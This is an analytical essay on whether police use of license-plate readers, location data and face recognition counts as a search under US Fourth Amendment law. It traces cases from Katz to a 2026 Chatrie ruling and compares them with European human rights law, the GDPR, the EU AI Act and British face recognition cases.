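The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. But if what the police do is not a search, the amendment does not restrict it, and they need neither a warrant nor any suspicion. American lawsuits over public cameras are therefore mostly about whether using them is a search.

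### Reasonable expectations of privacy

Until the 1960s, courts mainly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Under the test courts adopted from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable. Trespassing to obtain information still counts as a search.

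It is unclear how judges should determine what society accepts. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court's newest ruling on the subject, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether the test is about the privacy people expect or the privacy they should expect. If the test is about actual expectations, a government could shrink the right by announcing that it watches everyone. In practice, judges reason from earlier cases and compare a new technique with what police could do before.

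### From a beeper to phone records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads reveals the car's route to anyone who looks. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would let police monitor any citizen at will. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police ever adopted "dragnet type law enforcement practices". A year later, it held that police needed a warrant to use a beeper to learn that an object was inside a private house.

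The difficulty of following people became part of the legal argument in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. The Court ruled against the police because they had trespassed on the car to attach the device. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought such long tracking invaded the driver's privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people expected that police would not, and mostly could not, record every movement of a car for weeks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that GPS tracking evades two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility".

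Alito's reasoning makes a practical limit on surveillance a legal one. People reasonably expected not to be followed for a month because following them was hard, and under his reasoning the law still protects that expectation after following them becomes easy.

A majority adopted this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained phone company records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records placed him near the robberies with 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. It gave several reasons:

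- Phones go wherever their owners go, including into homes and doctors' offices.
- Police can get the records cheaply, at "the click of a button".
- The records go back in time and cover everybody, so police don't have to decide in advance whom to follow.

The justices also called their decision narrow and said they were not questioning "conventional" tools such as security cameras. They did not say whether a citywide network of linked cameras still counts as conventional.

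### Kerr's theory of adjustment

In 2011 Orin Kerr gave the name "equilibrium-adjustment" to his theory of how courts respond to new technology. He imagines a time when neither criminals nor police had any tools, and sees later changes in the rules as attempts to restore the balance of power between them. For example, cars helped smugglers get away before an officer could fetch a warrant, so in 1925 the Supreme Court let officers search a car without one if they had probable cause. After police began using thermal imagers to detect heat from inside a house, the Court ruled in 2001 that this was a search. It said it wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, and it quoted that aim again in *Chatrie*.

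The theory describes *Jones* and *Carpenter* well, since the justices in both cases compared the new technique with the labor of tailing someone. It is less useful for predicting a ruling, because it does not specify how large a shift in power must be to make surveillance a search. Bankston and Soltani tried to fill that gap with their tenfold rule. Judges must also choose a starting point for measuring the shift. A plate reader gives police far more power than a constable had in 1791, but it adds much less to the power of a department that already has security cameras on every main road.

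### Adding harmless observations together

Under the mosaic theory, a series of observations can together be a search even if no single one is. An appeals court introduced the theory into Fourth Amendment law in 2010, at an earlier stage of the *Jones* case. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see one of a person's trips but would never see them all. Someone who knew of them all could deduce whether the person goes to church every week, drinks heavily, is unfaithful or is receiving medical treatment, "and not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts".

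Kerr wrote the best-known criticism of the mosaic theory in 2012. Courts had traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation was a search on its own. Under the mosaic theory, they have to decide how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search, and whether to add GPS tracking to camera footage or one agency's observations to another's. If the surveillance becomes a search on the twentieth day, judges also have to decide whether to exclude the evidence from the first nineteen. Officers need to know the answers before they follow a suspect.

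These difficulties show that the rule is awkward, but not that the underlying idea is wrong. The research on location records shows that a few dozen sightings reveal things that one sighting does not. Courts have also drawn arbitrary lines elsewhere in criminal procedure. For example, when police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must generally confirm within 48 hours that they had probable cause.

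### The *Chatrie* decision

In *Chatrie*, an armed man robbed the Virginia credit union of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighboring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but police could learn nothing more. About three and a half weeks after the robbery, they obtained the geofence warrant, which gave them a list of 19 anonymous Google users and led them to Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential neighborhood right afterward.

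Chatrie argued that the warrant was invalid. The government replied that police had not needed one, because looking at two hours of someone's location data was not a search. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled two to one that there had been no search. The full court then split seven to seven on that question.

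On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant had made the search lawful.

Kagan first considered how much the data could reveal. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. The records in *Carpenter* had placed a phone only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Users also treated Location History as a kind of journal, which made it more their own than a phone company's records.

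Her other main reason was that Location History let police reconstruct people's movements in any area after the fact "with no real effort". They no longer had to choose a person or place to watch, because every place that later became interesting, "whether a crime scene or a protest march", had in effect been under surveillance all along. Earlier officers usually could not follow even one car everywhere, let alone any number of people in any number of places.

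The government mainly argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone's life. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally can be private. More fundamentally, she wrote, a search has no minimum size. An officer who opens a front door just far enough to see a rug has searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. Looking at only two hours is not a serious restriction when police can pick any two from a complete record of someone's movements. She called this feature "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers".

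Kagan also raised difficulties much like those Kerr had found in the mosaic theory, but she used them to argue for broader protection. She asked whether officers who could look at six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether a state and a federal investigation would each get six hours. The majority avoided these questions by refusing to set any exempt period.

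The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. Since the 1970s, the Court has held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company. Kagan declined to apply this "third-party doctrine." Google repeatedly urges people to turn on Location History and tells some that their phones will not work correctly without it, so users do not really choose to share all their movements.

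Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone on to rule that the later stages of the search were unlawful, because the officers themselves chose whose data to examine more closely. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

### Gorsuch and the dissenters

Gorsuch would drop the *Katz* test and ask whether the government searched someone's person, house, papers, or effects, the things the Fourth Amendment lists. He concluded that Chatrie's Location History was one of his effects, or personal property. Google described it in its terms as the user's information, Chatrie could edit or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property.

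This approach would probably protect drivers much less than Kagan's, because a driver can't edit or delete the photographs in a police database and has no obvious claim to own them. Gorsuch also asked why following Chatrie's movements digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without a warrant. Kagan would answer that the officer would have had to suspect him beforehand. But the records police obtained about Chatrie covered no more time because they hadn't suspected him, so her answer depends on courts judging the capacity to search everyone as well as the data on one person.

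Alito dissented, even though he had written the passage in *Jones* about practical protections. He thought two hours of data was far less than the weeks or months that had troubled him then. He argued that drivers and pedestrians have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public, and that the geofence centered on a credit union. He added that most Google users do without Location History, so those who turn it on do so voluntarily. He complained that under the majority's approach, all that matters is whether police can get location information easily with "a technology that did not exist in 'an earlier age'". This exaggerates Kagan's position, because she had given other reasons, including that people carry phones into private places. But Alito was right that ease of access had become more important than it was in *Carpenter*.

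He also called the ruling a pointless exercise. The good-faith exception would very likely keep Chatrie's conviction in place whatever the Court decided about the search. In July 2025 Google had moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of the rest, and wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed "data about his public movements".

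### Why public roads are still in dispute

Kagan gave two reasons why the beeper case, *Knotts*, did not help the government. First, a beeper is crude, since officers still have to follow the car. Second, officers in *Knotts* had tracked a car only on public roads, where anyone could see it, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and offices. She called the public roads "crucial" to the earlier decision.

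License plate readers record cars only on public roads, which is where police tracked the car in *Knotts*. Unlike the beeper in that case, they need nobody to follow the car, and they keep a history of everyone who drives past. Police departments can therefore quote Kagan's passage to argue that drivers still have no reasonable expectation of privacy on the road, while their opponents can point to the rest of the opinion, on effortless searches of people's past movements.

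The passage about public roads cannot settle the matter by itself, because Kagan also relied on *Jones*, in which five justices thought that tracking a car for four weeks invaded privacy even though the car was in public. Nobody in *Chatrie* asked her to reconcile that passage with *Jones* for cameras, so she did not need to.

### Planes over Baltimore and cameras on poles

Two appeals courts had already ruled on cameras in 2021, reaching opposite results on very different facts. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a contractor had flown planes over Baltimore for about twelve hours a day, photographing roughly 90% of the city and keeping the pictures for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as dots, but police could follow a dot to a house or match it with other information to identify the person. A narrow majority of the Fourth Circuit compared this to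 putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city and held that police conducted a search when they looked at the data. The majority distinguished the program from ordinary security cameras and from officers tailing someone for a short time. By then Baltimore had ended the program because of its mixed results.

In *United States v. Tuggle*, investigators fixed three cameras to utility poles and watched the outside of a suspected drug dealer's house in Illinois for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that this was not a search. The cameras showed a great deal about who came to the house but not where Tuggle went when he left. The judges were uneasy about their conclusion because they worried that the Constitution would stop protecting people from a surveillance technology once it became common, since people could no longer reasonably expect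 to avoid it.

The rulings can be reconciled, because Baltimore's planes followed people across a city, while the cameras outside Tuggle's home stayed in one place. It is still odd that 18 months of continuous recording outside his home intrudes less, in law, than aerial pictures that show a person as a dot. A plate-reader network falls between the two, since each camera stays in one place but together the cameras record people across a city.

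### "Not today" in Norfolk

In January 2026, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia gave one of the most detailed judicial accounts of a surveillance camera network in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued, arguing that Norfolk's 176 cameras at 75 sites amounted to an unlawful search of everyone who drove past them. The cameras had photographed each plaintiff's car hundreds of times.

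Judge Mark Davis divided the system into two steps, recording cars and looking them up. The drivers could sue over the recording because the cameras were capturing their cars every day, but not over the lookups, because outside the lawsuit no officer had looked up their plates and they did not expect anyone to. Davis thought this alone might defeat their claim, because photographs that nobody looks at or analyzes reveal nothing about where a person went, let alone all of that person's movements. His point closely resembles the access account of privacy.

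Davis did not rest his decision on that point, and went on to conclude that the records would not show enough even if officers did search them. The system read each plaintiff's full plate two to three times a day on average, even though their cars were among the 5% it recorded most. On days with more than one reading, the readings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and about three miles apart. The phone records in *Carpenter* contained 30 to 50 times as many location points a day. Davis compared Norfolk's view of its drivers to looking at each of Baltimore's aerial photographs through black paper with 75 holes in it, and wrote that the system had "many thousands more blind spots" than cameras.

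The plaintiffs replied that police could fill the gaps. Their experts had shown that software could estimate a driver's route from the readings, and officers can add doorbell footage or interviews. In the Baltimore case, too, police had needed other information to identify whose dot they were following. Davis answered that the planes had recorded the whole path, so officers only had to find out who was on it. Norfolk's cameras identify the car immediately but record only fragments of its path, and the more police work it takes to connect them, the less the cameras themselves can be said to track anyone. The distinction is fair, but software that predicts routes well would weaken it by reducing the work police have to do.

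One driver's expert also pointed out that police could monitor everyone who visited a place next to a camera. Users of the system can retrieve every photograph one camera took during a chosen period, much like drawing a geofence around the camera. Davis replied that police may lawfully put an ordinary camera outside a church and learn who attends, so a camera is not unconstitutional just because it reveals one intimate fact. On this reasoning, police could look up, without a warrant, every car that passed the addiction clinic last month.

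Davis gave weight to how little of the city the cameras covered. Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, which works out to one camera site for every 23 miles. This average understates how often drivers pass a camera, because the city put its cameras at busy intersections, near freeway ramps and on the main routes into and out of the city. The share of trips that pass at least one camera would be a better measure.

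The judge found that surveillance by plate readers in Norfolk was not yet too intrusive, but said it could become so. If a city had cameras on corner after corner, he wrote, the result might be the same as in the *Jones* concurrences.

The drivers have appealed, and their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* with the Fourth Circuit on April 13, eleven weeks before *Chatrie*. Outside groups filed briefs a week later. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) urges the judges to decide the case based on what the technology can do. A brief described in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) stresses that police pool their readings in connected databases that keep data for different lengths of time. The appeal was still pending in October, and no news of a decision had appeared by early December.

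### How courts have split since *Chatrie*

Before *Chatrie*, police had won nearly every such case. In March 2026, for example, the Fifth Circuit held in an opinion by Smith (2026) that using a plate reader to locate a suspect's vehicle was not a search. Police also won the first known ruling after *Chatrie*, *United States v. Riley*, which a federal court in California issued that September. Officers investigating two kidnappings had searched two cities' Flock cameras and found four photographs of the defendant's car in each city's system. In Reason, Kerr quotes the judge's conclusion that eight photographs could not reveal the defendant's associations or let police reconstruct his movements "with no real effort".

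The first major defeat for police came on October 1, in *United States v. Kyle*. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, searched Flock's national database for Melisa Kyle's car because it had a California plate. He found about 50 sightings in several states over the previous month. He then stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large amount of methamphetamine. According to Smalley, Alaniz had seen the car change lanes without signaling. But Jacob Sullum writes in *Reason* that the deputy had not yet seen any violation when he entered "traffic violation" as a reason for the database search.

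Judge Sara Hill ruled that looking up a month of Kyle's movements without a warrant was an unconstitutional search, and she excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that plate readers are less precise than phone records but rejected the argument about public roads, noting that phones "also move in public places where people can see you". She was troubled that police could passively record everyone's whereabouts for an extended period and then use the records for any purpose. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson told Smalley that no court had previously required a warrant for any plate-reader search.

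The next day, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit that challenged San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, directly rejected Hill's reasoning. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that after Hill's decision, the defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, asked Lewis to exclude evidence from a plate search. Lewis refused, writing that each reading gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" and that judges should not speculate about what Flock's network might become.

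None of these trial judges' decisions binds any other court. Matthew Tokson argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent state and federal cases point toward such use being unconstitutional, while Sullum describes most of the litigation as unsuccessful. Sullum is right that most of the rulings have gone against the challengers, but most judges ruled before *Chatrie*, so their decisions are weaker evidence of how appeals courts will rule now. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard a plate-reader case in July and had not decided it by mid-September. Kerr mentioned another argument in the Fifth Circuit that autumn.

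### The arguments on each side

The best case for calling a plate search a Fourth Amendment search starts with *Jones*. If four weeks of GPS tracking invades a driver's privacy on public roads, the fact that a driver was in public doesn't by itself rule out a search. Plate readers also have features that troubled the Court in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* more than GPS did. They record people whom nobody suspects, let an officer choose a target afterward, and cost almost nothing to search. Robert Frommer, one of the Norfolk drivers' lawyers, told Smalley that the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T".

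The best argument against treating the use of plate readers as a search is that they record only what drivers have always shown to everyone. States require cars to display plates so that police and others can read them, and if reading a plate once is not a search, it is hard to see why reading it again a mile away would be. Ease alone cannot make it a search, since officers can also look up a car's registered owner by computer in seconds, and courts do not treat that as one. Plate readers also reveal less than phone tracking, which shows when a phone's owner is inside a house or a doctor's office. A reader shows that a car passed an intersection, but usually not where it came from, where it stopped or who was driving.

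This second argument is strong for a single reading but weaker for a month of them. It would also permit too much, because it would still apply if a city put a camera on every corner and could replay every journey. Davis and the judges in *Knotts* both refused to go that far. The first argument could restrict too much. If what matters is that police can search a database effortlessly, an officer might need a warrant to check one camera for one stolen car, which few people would find intrusive.

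In a lecture published with Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr argues that courts have only two coherent choices, which are to treat the use of plate readers on public roads as always a search or as never one. He expects most people to want something in between, but he sees no good rule for it. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town had, police would install just under the limit. If it depended on combining data from different cameras, courts would have to decide when ordinary detective work becomes unconstitutional. So far the judges have mostly ignored his advice. Davis and Hill both took positions in the middle. Davis left open the possibility that cameras could become dense enough to violate the Constitution, and Hill objected to searches covering an extended period.

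### Camera density, retention and the query

The table compares what police could learn in the main cases. The figures for Norfolk are averages for the two drivers who sued.

| Case | Technology | Records about one person | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, 1983 | Beeper in a car | One trip lasting hours | No |
| *Jones*, 2012 | GPS on a car | 28 days, continuous | Yes, by trespass; five justices also found a privacy intrusion |
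| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Phone company records | 101 points a day | Yes |
| *Beautiful Struggle*, 2021 | Cameras on planes | Daytime movements outdoors for 45 days | Yes |
| *Tuggle*, 2021 | Three cameras on poles | One house for about 18 months | No |
| *Norfolk*, January 2026 | 176 plate readers | 2 to 3 full plate readings a day for 21 days | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Google Location History | Two hours, a point about every two minutes | Yes |
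| *Riley*, September 2026 | Two cities' plate readers | Eight photographs | No |
| *Kyle*, October 2026 | National plate-reader network | About 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

The number of records does not explain the results, because the counts are similar. Two hours of Location History contains about 60 points. Norfolk's system would hold roughly 40 to 60 full readings of each plaintiff's plate at any time, and Alaniz found about 50 sightings of Kyle's car. Google's points track movement almost continuously over a short period, while the plate readings are scattered over weeks. Neither kind of record is obviously more private, since a short, complete one can reveal a single visit to a clinic and a long, patchy one can reveal a weekly habit.

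Kyle's car was recorded less than twice a day, less often than the Norfolk drivers' cars, so camera density cannot be why Hill and Davis disagreed. Density still matters under Davis's approach, because more cameras would leave fewer gaps. But a city can add cameras gradually, and no single new camera would clearly make a lawful network unlawful. A driver who wanted to challenge the network would have to keep returning to court as it grew.

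Retention periods don't distinguish the cases either. Norfolk's 21-day retention period is shorter than the 28 days of tracking in *Jones* but three times the seven days that were enough in *Carpenter*. After *Chatrie*, it is hard to argue that deleting records after three weeks prevents a later query from being a search, at least if drivers have any protected interest in their movements on the road. A short retention period limits how far back officers can look. The period would matter more if courts asked whether the whole database is complete enough to resemble the one in *Chatrie*.

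The largest difference between the Norfolk and Oklahoma cases is that a deputy looked up Kyle's movements. Nobody had looked up the Norfolk plaintiffs, so they had to challenge the recording itself. If courts judge only queries, they can require a warrant to search a suspect's past movements while letting the cameras keep recording. This would restrict searches like Alaniz's but probably not alerts for stolen cars, since an alert shows only a car's current location.

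But innocent drivers would have difficulty enforcing a rule about queries. Kyle learned of the search because prosecutors used the resulting evidence against her. Most people whose plates an officer looks up never find out, and under Davis's reasoning they cannot sue over a search they do not expect. A rule about the whole database would let them challenge the recording of their plates, but a court that accepted the challenge might have to shut down a network that police also use to find missing people and stolen cars.

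Judges who consider the whole database must also decide whose database to consider. Davis examined 176 cameras in one city, whose data police share only within Virginia, while Alaniz could search a national network. A search for the same plate may show an officer one local reading or a month of travel across several states. Under Kagan's reasoning in *Chatrie*, what officers could have looked up matters as well as what they did look up, so a small local query might count as a search if the system covered most of the country.

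## European and British law on cameras and face recognition

American courts first ask whether the police have carried out a search. European judges are quicker to find that surveillance in public affects someone's rights, but the government can then try to justify it. These judges apply the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including Britain, and is separate from the European Union.

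Article 8 of the Convention gives everyone a right to respect for their private life. A government that interferes with that right must show that it acted under a law clear enough for people to foresee how officials would use it, and for a legitimate aim such as preventing crime. The interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it answers a pressing need and is proportionate to it.

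### Watching, recording and identifying

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes watching from recording. *Case of Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003) repeated an earlier ruling that a guard who watches a street through a camera does much the same as a passer-by, but concerns about private life may arise once there is a "systematic or permanent record". *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) restated that merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with the right to respect for private life, whatever the authorities do with it later. This can apply even if the information is only about what the person did in public.

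Judge Davis took nearly the opposite view in the Norfolk case, where he doubted that plate records revealed anything if nobody had looked them up. Under the European Court of Human Rights' approach, recording the woman at the clinic could interfere with her rights even if the server erased the recording before anyone watched it. She might still lose on that point, because the judges also consider how systematic a record is and whether it identifies anyone.

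Being unnamed in a photograph protects people less now that face recognition can identify them. In *Friedl v. Austria* (1995), police had photographed demonstrators. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases, saw little intrusion, partly because the police had not recorded names or tried to identify anyone by computer. That reasoning made sense when identifying people in a crowd took a lot of work. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights treated the possibility that police could use face recognition on stored photographs as part of the interference with private life.

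A government can interfere with someone's private life and still win the case if the interference was justified. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the judges held that tracking a suspect's car by GPS interfered with his private life, but that the police were justified because they were investigating bombings.

### A man with a knife in Brentwood

Late one night in August 1995, Geoffrey Peck, who was suffering from depression, walked through the center of Brentwood in Essex with a kitchen knife and tried to kill himself by cutting his wrists. A council camera filmed him just afterward. The operator saw only a man with a knife and alerted the police. They took the knife from him and got him medical help. Peck later accepted that the camera may have saved his life.

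The council then used the pictures to advertise its cameras. It printed two of them in its newsletter without hiding his face, and released footage to a regional news program with about 350,000 viewers and to a BBC series that averaged 9.2 million. The broadcasters masked him poorly, and the BBC's trailers did not mask him at all, so friends, neighbors and colleagues recognized him. The Press Complaints Commission rejected his complaint because the events took place in a high street open to public view. The British courts also ruled against him.

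The Strasbourg judges held that the council had violated Article 8. Peck was in a public street, but he was not taking part in a public event, and people saw the moment "to an extent which far exceeded any exposure to a passer-by". The judges accepted that the council had acted under a law and for a legitimate aim, since publicity could help the cameras deter crime. But it had not needed to expose him, because it could have asked for his consent, masked the pictures itself or demanded written promises from the broadcasters.

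The California couple photographed at a market lost their case because they had exposed themselves to the public gaze. In *Peck*, the judges found that Peck had not accepted an audience of millions by being visible to a few people late at night. But he complained only about the release of the footage, so they did not decide whether the council could film the street.

### The protester on the Moscow metro

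On August 23, 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. The next day, an anti-extremism unit found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service. The pictures did not give his name, but police identified him in less than two days. Officers arrested him on the metro a week after the protest. He said they told him that its face recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

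Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The Strasbourg judges inferred that police had used it, because the government did not deny it and there was no other explanation for how quickly police had found him. Other people challenging automated surveillance may need courts to draw similar inferences, because they can seldom prove how police found them if they were never told.

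In considering whether the police had been justified, the judges called face recognition particularly intrusive and said that live use requires "the highest level of justification". The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the Convention protects more strongly than most other information. Yet his offense was minor, and he had not blocked anyone or damaged anything. Russian law allowed face recognition for any offense, and the government pointed to no procedure for authorizing or supervising it. The judges found violations of his rights to private life and free expression, and warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting.

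The judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* expressly declined to decide whether police may use face recognition in general. Cocito (2024) reads the ruling to mean that the technology is highly intrusive but not inherently incompatible with fundamental rights. A government with detailed rules and a more serious crime to investigate could well win a similar case.

### What data protection law adds

Data protection law applies as soon as a camera records an identifiable person, whereas people usually bring a human rights case after something has gone wrong. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies, while a separate directive covers the police. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

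Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it in an incompatible way. A shop that films its entrance to deter theft cannot freely use the footage to study which customers visit the clinic next door. Under the principle of storage limitation, an organization may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. These rules partly replace the practical limits that separate filing cabinets and human forgetting once placed on monitoring. But the rules are flexible, and an organization can try to get around them by describing its purpose broadly.

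The GDPR gives stronger protection to biometric data used to identify people, forbidding its processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Police may process it only where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A photograph of a face counts as biometric data only once software measures the face to identify someone, so ordinary footage gains this protection when police run face recognition on it.

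This stronger protection depends on whether data describes a person's body, not on how well it can be used to track them. A license plate is personal data but not biometric data, even though a year of plate records can reveal more than one face match. Re-identifying someone by a yellow raincoat would probably also fall outside the definition of biometric data.

### The EU ban on live face recognition

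The EU's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police since February 2025. Its wording, reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, forbids law enforcement authorities to use "'real-time' remote biometric identification systems" in publicly accessible spaces. "Remote" identification means matching people against a database, typically at a distance and without their taking part, so unlocking a phone with one's face does not count. Publicly accessible spaces include privately owned ones. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police putting face recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

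The ban covers use, so companies may still develop and sell these systems. A shop that scans faces for its own purposes also falls outside it, but has to comply with the GDPR. Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
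- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* gives the text of the last two. The listed crimes include murder, rape and armed robbery, but not shoplifting. Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular person they are looking for, so they could not load it with photos of everyone who has missed a court date.

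According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, each use should have "an express and specific authorisation" from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

The exceptions are also optional for member states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Until a state passes its own law allowing them, its police are under a total ban. An interviewee in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* expected "some fragmentation" between countries as a result. There is little practical experience with the exceptions so far. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, by the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, calls them rather general and describes a first decision that relied on Recital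 35. The deciding authority weighed the effect on people's rights as well as whether the technology worked.

The EU left the Act's ban on live identification unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds prohibitions on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

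### Searching recordings under lighter rules

The ban does not apply when police search stored footage instead of a live feed. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the rules for searching recordings. These rules are part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and take effect later than the ban.

| | Live identification | Search of recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
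| Crimes a suspect may be sought for | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of four years or more | Any criminal offense |
| Who approves it | Court or independent authority | Court or administrative authority |
| Latest time to apply | 24 hours after an urgent start | 48 hours |
| When police need no approval | Never | First identification of a possible suspect from facts tied to the offense |

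Police may not run untargeted searches of recordings that have no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. They must document each search, and may not make a decision that has harmful legal effects for someone based on a match alone.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* summarizes the Commission's guidelines, under which a search generally stops being live once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. Police can therefore wait for a crowd to go home and then search the same faces under the lighter rules for recorded footage.

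If the concern is the loss of practical limits, the stricter rules should arguably apply to recordings. Officers could always stand in a station and look for a wanted man, and live face recognition speeds this up. Retrospective search lets them identify everyone who walked past last week, which no number of officers could have done. It also requires them to keep pictures of people nobody suspects, whereas a live system can discard those pictures immediately. In *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court was troubled by this same power to reconstruct the past.

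There are still good reasons to regulate live use more strictly. An alert can lead officers to stop someone within a minute, with little time to notice a mistake, and live use lets police arrest protesters before a march is over. A judge can review a search of recordings before anyone acts on it. These reasons concern police use of force and the speed at which they act, not how much they can find out.

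The rule against untargeted searches replaces more of the old limits than the distinction between live and recorded footage does. An officer could not legally run face recognition on a month of footage to list everyone who entered the clinic, with no crime in mind. After the stabbing, the officer could use a picture of the attacker to look for a name, without prior approval. It is less clear whether police could also name every patient in the waiting room, since each search must be strictly necessary to the investigation. The rule comes close to Nissenbaum's distinction between the two searches, but it applies only to biometric identification, so an officer could search the plates of every car parked outside without breaking it.

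What the rule allows also depends on which acts a legislature makes crimes. Glukhin's offense was administrative, so a search for him would not have had the required link to a criminal offense. If a parliament made unannounced protest a crime, police could identify a protester from a photograph without asking a judge, and the Convention would be the main remaining obstacle. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament restricted events such as Budapest Pride and authorized police to use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events.

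### Why South Wales Police lost and London's police won

The AI Act doesn't bind British police, but the Convention does. In *R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live face recognition was unlawful, though a force could fix all the faults the court found and keep using the cameras. The force's policies had no clear criteria for whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. This left so much to officers' discretion that the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The judges also found that the force had assessed the risks to privacy inadequately and had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex.

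London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed face recognition policy in September 2024. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, challenged it. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice's summary of its April 21 judgment, explains why they lost.

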